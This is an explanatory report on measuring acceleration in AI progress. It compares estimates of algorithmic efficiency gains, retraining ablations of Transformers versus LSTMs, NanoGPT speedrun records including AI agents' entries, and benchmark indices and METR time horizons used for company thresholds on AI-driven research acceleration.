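The table expresses each of the main estimates as the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given result. The ranges for the two studies by Ho's teams and for Erdil and Besiroglu are based on 95% intervals, and those for Scher and Epoch AI are 80% intervals.

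| Estimate | Scope | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers | 1.7× | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, pretraining | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher (2025) | Catch-up, including post-training | 20× | 2× to 200× |
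| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | Shared progress in language models | About 3× | Not given |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Language models, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

### Data, post-training and inference

Epoch AI's review suggests that carefully filtered and synthetic data could account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. The equation for language models cannot test this, because a cleaner dataset and a method that learns more from the same dataset have the same effect on the loss.

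Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), is more sceptical. From records of a public contest to train small language models quickly, Gundlach estimates that methods improved about 1.6× a year with data and model size fixed, and about 2.2× a year when changes in data are included. Much of the difference between the two rates may come from choosing the right amount of data and not repeating it needlessly. Gundlach thinks better data may matter more for specialized tests such as advanced mathematics.

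Companies seldom publish how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody can reliably estimate a trend, though researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of a single change. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It estimated the efficiency gain at roughly tenfold.

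Efficiency in inference, the running of a finished model, is separate from efficiency in training. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5× to 10× a year. To separate the effect of better algorithms from those of competition and cheaper hardware, they looked at open models and adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists this figure beside the 8-month estimate for pretraining and a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures are close, but they do little to confirm each other because the first concerns the cost of running models, the second concerns training and the third is an informal guess.

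### Biases in the published record

In most datasets, compute and methods improve together, since few developers train a very large model with old methods or a tiny one with new methods. If the equation underestimates the effect of compute, it attributes too much of the improvement to time, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high. The LLaMA families help with this problem, but they come from a single company, and the estimates from them differed by a factor of five. There may also be no single rate, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend on the scale of training.

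Developers also choose how much compute and data to use based partly on how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can distort the estimate in either direction. If companies with better methods also use more data, the equation attributes some of the gain from the methods to the data and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, it overestimates progress.

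Some evidence supports the second case. In experiments that kept methods fixed, the exponent for data, β, was about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Since the rate of progress in using data is b/β, the larger exponent would make it nine times slower, and a gain of about 2.5× a year would become about 1.1×. Whitfill describes this as a first-pass calculation. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and offered another explanation, that about 80% of their models with known compute fell in a range where the competing scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

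A constant bias would matter less for a threshold than for the rate itself. If both the baseline and the current rate were nine times too high, the acceleration factor would still be correct. A changing bias would distort it. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and as 93% when they tended to be used with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). If the industry moved from the first pattern to the second, the measured rate would rise more than fivefold with no real acceleration. The exact numbers depend on Whitfill's assumptions, but companies' strategies have certainly changed since 2012.

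Missing models cause a similar problem. Researchers have to leave out models whose training compute they don't know, including many of the most advanced ones. Scher gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which probably reached the same level as xAI's Grok 3 earlier and with less compute. Including it would have made progress after that point look slower. But the critic expected missing models to make progress look slower than it really is in most cases. Estimates also depend on which developers are included. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for one fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when they added smaller ones.

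### Detecting a doubling

Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress in language models had changed. They let the rate differ before and after a chosen year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and that they could have missed a smaller one with the data they had.

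This is because the intervals are so wide. Suppose a company knew for certain that better methods were now doubling its effective compute every 4.2 months. Its acceleration factor would be 2 relative to the central estimate of 8.4 months. But across the 95% interval for the baseline, the factor could be from 1.1 to 3.4, and across the interval from the ten best specifications, it could be from 0.4, a sharp slowdown, to 4.2.

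In practice the current rate is uncertain too. If the company measured it with the same proportional error as the baseline, and the two errors were independent, a measured factor of 2 would have an interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.5. To rule out a factor below 1.5, each estimate would need an error about a third as large. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would require about eight times as many models from each period, or over 1,800, and developers will never release that many frontier models in a few months.

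The baseline for overall progress is less uncertain, because researchers know the growth of compute more precisely. If compute grows 4× a year and efficiency doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, effective compute grows between 7× and 25× a year. But doubling the rate squares these figures, so the growth a company would need to meet the threshold ranges from about 51× to about 645× a year, depending on the baseline.

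Comparing different estimates can also suggest an acceleration that may not exist. The 2024 estimate for language models was about 2.7× a year, and Epoch AI's 2026 guess was 10×. On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is 2.3 times the first. However, the newer figure includes post-training and is based on different evidence, so much of the difference could come from what each estimate counts. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but does not treat the gap between the estimates as proof.

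Progress is also too uneven for a short period to represent a trend. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If an innovation of that size arrived in one year on top of the usual gains, algorithmic progress that year would be about three times the baseline rate, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

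The disagreement also matters for forecasting whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute or staff. Tadepalli (2026) modelled this question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and found that the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. More published training results would reduce the random error in estimates of that rate, but not the bias from developers' choices. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers themselves control the compute and methods.

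## Experiments that retrain models with old and new methods

Researchers can avoid many of the biases in published records by training the models themselves. They train one model with an innovation and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. In an ablation, they start from a modern model and replace or remove one part at a time.

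A team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT ran a series of these experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised). They wanted to know which innovations produced the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies.

### Small gains in small models

For the ablations, the team used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, retuned the learning rate, and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. These are very weak models, since a loss of 5.3 is equivalent to guessing the next token from 200 equally likely options.

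| Component | Purpose | Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Adds a nonlinear step inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalization | Keeps the model's internal values in a stable range | After each layer to before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | Sets how each step adjusts the weights | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
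| Learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the steps during training | Among three common schedules | Under 1.05× |

When the team reverted every component except the optimizer at once, the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A likely reason is that an old component works worse among modern ones than it did in its original setting, so reverting one component at a time exaggerates how much its successor contributed.

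The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design that Transformers replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can refer directly to any earlier token. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted from the separate gains. Including published estimates for innovations the team did not test, such as better datasets, raised the total to about 76 times. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times larger than that total.

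### Gains that grow with compute

To see whether the gains depended on scale, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs over a similar range. At a loss of 4.4, the Transformer's advantage had grown from 7.9× to 29×.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because the two follow different scaling laws. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the team fitted the remaining loss as A × C^(−α), where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so the Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two amounts, grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4. The old-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to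 the modern one's, which suggests that the smaller improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

Another gain that depends on scale came from rebalancing model size and data. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, the research behind the Chinchilla model showed that the two should grow in about equal proportion. Gundlach's team calculated the benefit from published formulas rather than from an experiment. They also had to assume that developers had followed the 2020 rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they had.

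Extending these results to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, small innovations outside the study, or errors in the extrapolation. Those errors could be large. By the usual rule of thumb, the biggest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the team extrapolated by a factor of roughly 65,000. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. An earlier version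 of the study put the total at 21,400×, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. That closely matched Ho and colleagues' figure, but the revised total does not, so the experiments are weak evidence for that number. The finding that two changes account for most of the measured progress is more reliable, since it held in all the variations the team tried.

### One method, several rates of progress

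Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, and its advantage doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. Two laboratories adopt it in the same year and discover nothing afterwards. One keeps its compute fixed, and the other increases its compute tenfold every year.

| Years since adoption | Advantage over the old method, compute fixed at 10¹⁸ | Compute of the growing laboratory | Its advantage over the old method |
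|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10× | 10¹⁸ | 10× |
| 1 | 10× | 10¹⁹ | 20× |
| 2 | 10× | 10²⁰ | 40× |
| 3 | 10× | 10²¹ | 80× |

Efficiency measured against the old method doubles every year at the growing laboratory and does not change at the other. Neither laboratory is making any algorithmic progress when measured against the new method.

If the growing laboratory starts to increase its compute 100-fold a year, its advantage over the old method grows 4× a year instead of 2×, and its effective compute grows 400× instead of 20×. Both growth rates double on a logarithmic scale, without any new ideas. A company that separated the effects of compute and methods in the usual way would attribute part of this acceleration to better methods, and might then credit AI with finding them.

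Measured growth in efficiency can depend on which older design is the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, use only part of their network for each token. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the efficiency of a series of such models, trained with ever more compute, grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to ordinary Transformers. The 0% figure depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Forethought cites two studies in which this advantage grows with compute, to about 7× at 10²² operations in one and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other.

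The rate for the whole period varies in the same way. For a developer training at 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach's team put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 20×, or 1.3× a year. For a developer whose compute grew in line with that of notable models, the gain was 2.1× a year. A company therefore needs to specify both a reference method and a scale to give its baseline for algorithmic progress a definite value. None of the three companies' thresholds does this.

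The choice of years matters just as much when a few discoveries account for most of the progress. Without the move to Transformers and the rebalancing, the remaining improvement would be 2.6×, or about 9% a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about an eighth of the rate with both included, so a baseline rate taken from years without a major discovery would be easy to double.

### Contests to train a model faster

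Public contests record each improvement as someone submits it, whereas in an ablation researchers choose which innovations to test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text called FineWeb. The fastest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips wins. An early version of the code, described in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, reached almost the same loss as the original program with half as much text.

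METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, as the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that a group of Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May. In June, an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026).

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months, as a contributor recounts in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

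| Period | Record at start and end | Approximate time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 2 months |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 minutes throughout | No clear progress |
| July to October 2025 | 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds | 8 months |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 2 minutes 20 seconds to 77 seconds | 9 months |

Progress in late 2025 was a quarter as fast as in the first period, but immeasurably faster than in the second.

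Much of the early progress came from applying known ideas to old code. METR attributed a factor of 6.7 in the 31-fold speedup to techniques that contributors imported directly, a factor of 3.0 to ideas they adapted and a factor of only 1.6 to ideas they invented for the contest. This affects how to calculate the annual rate. A 31-fold gain over the contest's first 22 months is about 6.5× a year. But because the starting code reproduced a model from 2019, Gundlach spreads a similar gain over seven years, which gives about 1.6× a year.

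A related project, nanochat, suggests a similar rate. Its creator, Andrej Karpathy, calculated in January 2026 that the cost of matching GPT-2's largest version had fallen from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years, or 2.5× a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware. Gundlach estimates that the price of computation fell about tenfold over roughly the same period, which leaves about 1.8× a year for better methods and data.

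Contest times are a reasonable proxy for training compute efficiency. Gundlach estimated that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and that running the chips more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

### AI agents in the speedrun

The contest also gives AI agents a clear target that people have already spent months trying to beat. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and Jiang, 2025) gave agents 19 tasks. In each task, the agent received the code for one human record and had to reproduce the next record. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

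By early 2026, the official history credited agents with four new records, each shared with a person. One system, described in *Aster* (2026), cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by using the chips' memory better and avoiding unnecessary calculations. METR judged all four improvements to be shallow or moderate, but noted that recent human records were similar. It also didn't know how much guidance the agents had received or how many attempts had failed, so the record history is weak evidence of how much the agents contributed.

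In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than the agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a speedrun record set in March. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated very roughly that each 1% improvement in the speedrun cost $2,500 in human labour, so $10,000 spent on human work would have gained about 4%.

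Agents did better on a separate track of the contest, where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings and try to use the fewest training steps. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that agents had reached 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990. The agents made about 10,000 runs and borrowed heavily from human entries. When the company required novel ideas, they could not even improve on the baseline.

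Prime Intellect's August follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, tested 18 models without internet access. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, 82% of the way to a new human record of 2,600. It did this by testing carefully and retrying ideas that had failed under earlier settings. No model produced a fundamentally new method, which limits what the agents could contribute if progress depends on rare discoveries like the Transformer, but agents that can search for days are already useful where progress depends on many small improvements.

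### From small models to frontier training

Some ideas from the speedrun work at much larger scales. Developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimizer invented for the contest. Other tricks suit only one size of model or exploit the contest's target, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of them not to scale. Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but frontier models are far larger.

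Small experiments can also miss the most valuable methods. Rebalancing model size and data brought little benefit at the scales Kaplan and colleagues studied, and a method could even perform worse than the alternatives at small scale but better at large scale. If AI agents screen thousands of ideas on small models, they may mostly find the improvements that matter least at the frontier.

Repeating the historical comparison at full scale would be very expensive. The MIT team estimates that an LSTM would need over 1,000 times the compute of the 2023 Transformer to match it. At any scale, an old method may also look inefficient only because nobody has found its best settings. The team found little published work on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

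A company could avoid some of these problems by keeping one recent training recipe as its reference and using it to train models at several scales each year. This baseline would not change with the choice of old method, but it would cover only pretraining. The MIT experiments leave out reinforcement learning and reasoning, which have driven much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning probably also becomes more effective with scale, but no one has yet measured how its efficiency changes with compute.

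## Benchmark trends as a measure of acceleration

Benchmark scores reflect every way of improving a model, including the reinforcement learning and reasoning that retraining experiments leave out. They are therefore the most direct evidence of the aggregate capability progress that Anthropic's threshold refers to. But a single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models solve nearly all of it. To follow progress for longer, analysts combine many benchmarks into an index or, as METR does, use tasks of very different lengths.

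### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on about 37 benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built in a similar way:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The constant a describes how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. In the ECI, benchmarks replace single questions, and P is the model's score on a benchmark. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores at once.

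A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises the score to 73%, two to 88% and three to 95%. Going from 50% to 73% is therefore the same gain in ability as going from 88% to 95%. The models need not all take the same tests. If one model took an easy and a medium test, and another took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test allows them to be compared.

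The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better. Stretching the whole scale would change the points gained per year but not the acceleration factor.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, applies the method to the company's own models, including unreleased ones, and adds internal benchmarks. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the AECI's benchmarks differ from Epoch's, but his best guess is that the AECI includes more coding and agentic tasks (where a model takes many steps by itself), while progress at the top of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics. If so, a model that improved mainly at coding would gain more on the AECI. Anthropic also seems to have given the score of 130 to a later version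 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI did, which makes its newest scores slightly too high by Epoch's standard. This distorts comparisons with other companies' models but doesn't change an acceleration factor calculated within the AECI.

### Finding a break in the trend

To measure acceleration, an analyst can fit one straight line to the scores before some date, the breakpoint, and a line with a different slope after it. The second slope divided by the first is the acceleration factor. Suppose a company released seven models with these scores:

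| Month of release | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 122 | 130 | 136 |

Real analyses fit the lines to all the points, but here we can simply draw one line from the first model to the model at the breakpoint, and another from that model to the latest one.

| Breakpoint | Latest model included | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration factor |
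|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 22 | Month 24 | 12 | 48 | 4.0 |
| Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Month 22 | Month 30 | 12 | 21 | 1.75 |
| Month 24 | Month 30 | 15 | 12 | 0.8 |

The same company seems to have quadrupled its pace or slowed down, depending on where the analyst breaks the trend line and when they look. But a simpler description fits all seven scores exactly: the company gained 12 points a year throughout, plus a single jump of 6 points in month 24. Only later models' scores can show which description is right. A model released in month 36 should score 142 if the jump was a one-off, or 146.5 if the pace has been 21 points a year since month 22.

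In April 2026, Anthropic estimated how much its pace of progress had increased with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organizations. The result depended on the choice of breakpoint. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate relied on about two months of progress.

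An analyst who chooses the breakpoint after seeing the scores will tend to put it just before the biggest jump. Judging each curve by how well it predicts later models' scores helps guard against this. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, checked their predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. It also filled in daily values between releases, because otherwise a company can seem to be improving faster just by releasing models more often.

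Separate straight lines for reasoning models and older models gave the best predictions on the three metrics that showed acceleration. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Several curves that bend steadily upward predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up since 2023 but not exactly how much.

### METR's time horizon

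METR's time horizon uses human working time as its scale. For the original study, published in March 2025, METR recruited people with relevant expertise and timed them on software and research tasks. They earned more for speed or success, and had up to eight hours. METR took the typical time of those who succeeded as the length of each task. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each agent's results:

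P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which P is 50%. The constant β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR has since revised both the tasks and the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes version 1.1, from January 2026, as the same method with a larger set of tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used new and harder tasks.

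| Published | Period or models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2024 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | about 4.3 months |
| November 2026 | Public models, with harder tasks added | about 3.6 months |

The latest estimate gives an acceleration factor of 1.9 relative to the first estimate, but only 1.2 relative to the January estimate. Most of the increase in pace therefore happened before Anthropic's models began to score above their own trend. Because the task sets differ, a change as small as 1.2× could also come from the tasks.

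The human times are a weak point. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that this matters more for the horizons than for the trend. The re-analysis allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. An error as large as the typical difference between people could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is because getting every time wrong by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

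ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR estimates.

### Why the newest models are harder to measure

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". When only a few tasks are unsolved, the estimate of a new model's ability depends heavily on them. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. If so, a smooth line is weak evidence that ability is improving smoothly, and a brief acceleration could be hard to see.

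Horizon estimates also depend on choices in the statistical model. In a March note on a set of about 230 tasks, METR (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%. For the 80% horizons, it suggested an upward correction of about 20%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 50%.

Using the harder tasks, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks. This undermines a scale based on human time, because if no available person can do a task as well as the model, there is no human time to use for comparison. Specialists would also need 2,700 hours to make two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 27 hours.

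Another difficulty with tasks that require judgment is that people have to score them. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but projects that can't be scored automatically don't fit easily into a success curve.

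### Acceleration or a single jump

When Mythos Preview appeared, Todd estimated that it represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months. Outside estimates on Epoch's scale put the model on trend. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that the two measurements were not independent, because the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores. The two charts mainly measure different things, Anthropic's progress and the field's. Anthropic had been behind its competitors, so the model could be a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the field.

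Todd considered a large training run, catching up and chance the most plausible explanations. Two others are more relevant to a threshold. AI might be learning general skills for long tasks, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd suggested watching whether Mythos could complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's estimate was 4 hours, compared with about 1 hour for Opus 4.6. That was less than Todd had projected, but still a large gain for two months.

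Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and its benchmark results fit the earlier trend, which was evidence against acceleration. This is weak evidence about later progress, since Opus 4.7 was a smaller model and there had been little time to use Mythos in building it.

By November the dispute was about whether the pace had changed after Mythos. thezvi had always doubted that Mythos was a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but concedes that this was a valid reading of the public models. In thezvi's view, unreleased models ruled it out because they scored well above the line it predicted. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7×, and adding the unreleased models raised it to the 1.9× that METR reported from its investigation inside the company.

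Evidence from outside Anthropic is weaker. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. Epoch's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two figures come from different indexes. Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks much of the acceleration was catching up. If so, Anthropic's pace should fall once it leads the field, whereas if the acceleration came from AI's help, the pace should stay high.

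The public record therefore supports an acceleration around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The case for a second acceleration since late 2025 depends largely on models that outsiders cannot test.

### Whether equal gains on the scale are equal gains in ability

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units that represent the same difference everywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Suppose each point above 150 on a benchmark took only half as much extra ability as a point below it. A company whose models improved at a constant rate would seem to double its pace once they passed 150.

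The time horizon has a measurable distortion of this kind. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

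The best models passed through the easy range between GPT-4 (a horizon of 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about 50 minutes, in early 2025). Over those two years, their horizons grew faster than their ability, so some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may be an artefact. This also makes later acceleration look smaller, because it inflates part of the baseline it is compared with.

One reply is that different scales roughly agree. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, Epoch's 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's January estimate for the 50% horizon. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both measures depend heavily on coding and could be distorted in the same way.

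Comparing companies whose models have different scores gives a better test of whether an apparent speedup is real. If a stretched scale caused it, every company's models should seem to accelerate when they reach the same score, whereas a real speedup in a company's research should appear at a particular date, whatever its models' score. Outsiders could check this only with an index that covers several companies, including their recent models.

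Saturation distorts an index in a similar way. On a test of 100 equally difficult questions, with a equal to 1, improving from 50 correct answers to 51 implies a gain of 0.04 units of ability, but improving from 98 to 99 implies a gain of 0.7, about 18 times as much. When scores are near the maximum, a lucky guess or a faulty question could therefore look like rapid progress. Harder benchmarks reduce this error but change what the index measures.

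### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so progress on benchmarks may be faster than progress in general. Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth metric, which is based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

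Company records allow a more direct comparison. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, the estimated success of agents on the staff's research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through each pair of figures gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
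|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than on METR's tasks, and was still far below 27 hours. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. A claim about acceleration can therefore depend on how reliable the work has to be. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* described a similar split on METR's own tasks, where the 80% horizons of recent models had returned to an older, slower trend while the 50% horizons kept climbing.

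Naam's analysis of the OpenAI data gives a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The figure for Google is 9 minutes. Horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the popular charts badly overstate both AI's present abilities and their growth. The claim about growth is less secure, because OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff now delegate harder work, the success rates understate progress.

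An index weighted towards coding still has some value for a threshold about AI research, since coding is a large part of the work. Todd prefers Anthropic's index for this reason. But the weighting that makes the index useful as a leading indicator also makes it a weaker measure of aggregate capability, because it could show a doubling while AI's ability to choose research directions and judge results improved no faster than before.

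### A slow baseline and late releases

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed over those years, which supports this. Capability scores suggest the opposite, since both the ECI and METR's time horizon began rising faster in early 2024, around the start of METR's baseline for Anthropic.

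If a company's pace increased during the baseline period, steady progress afterwards can look like acceleration. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year for the first half of the baseline period and 20 points a year for the second half, after the company moved to reasoning models. The average is 15 points a year, so if the company keeps gaining 20, its acceleration factor is 1.3, even though its pace hasn't changed since the middle of the baseline period. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by also using the company's fastest past progress as a baseline, but only if the fast period lasted for at least three model generations.

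Release dates can also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a company finishes training one model in January and releases it in July, then finishes the next a year later and releases it after two months. Training ended 12 months apart, but the releases were only 8 months apart, so progress seems 1.5 times as fast. Holding back the second model for longer would have made progress look slower. Analysts can correct for this by using the dates when training ended, but companies rarely publish them. The Indian Express reports that METR had these dates for Anthropic's three newest unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

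## Pretraining loss as a measure of acceleration

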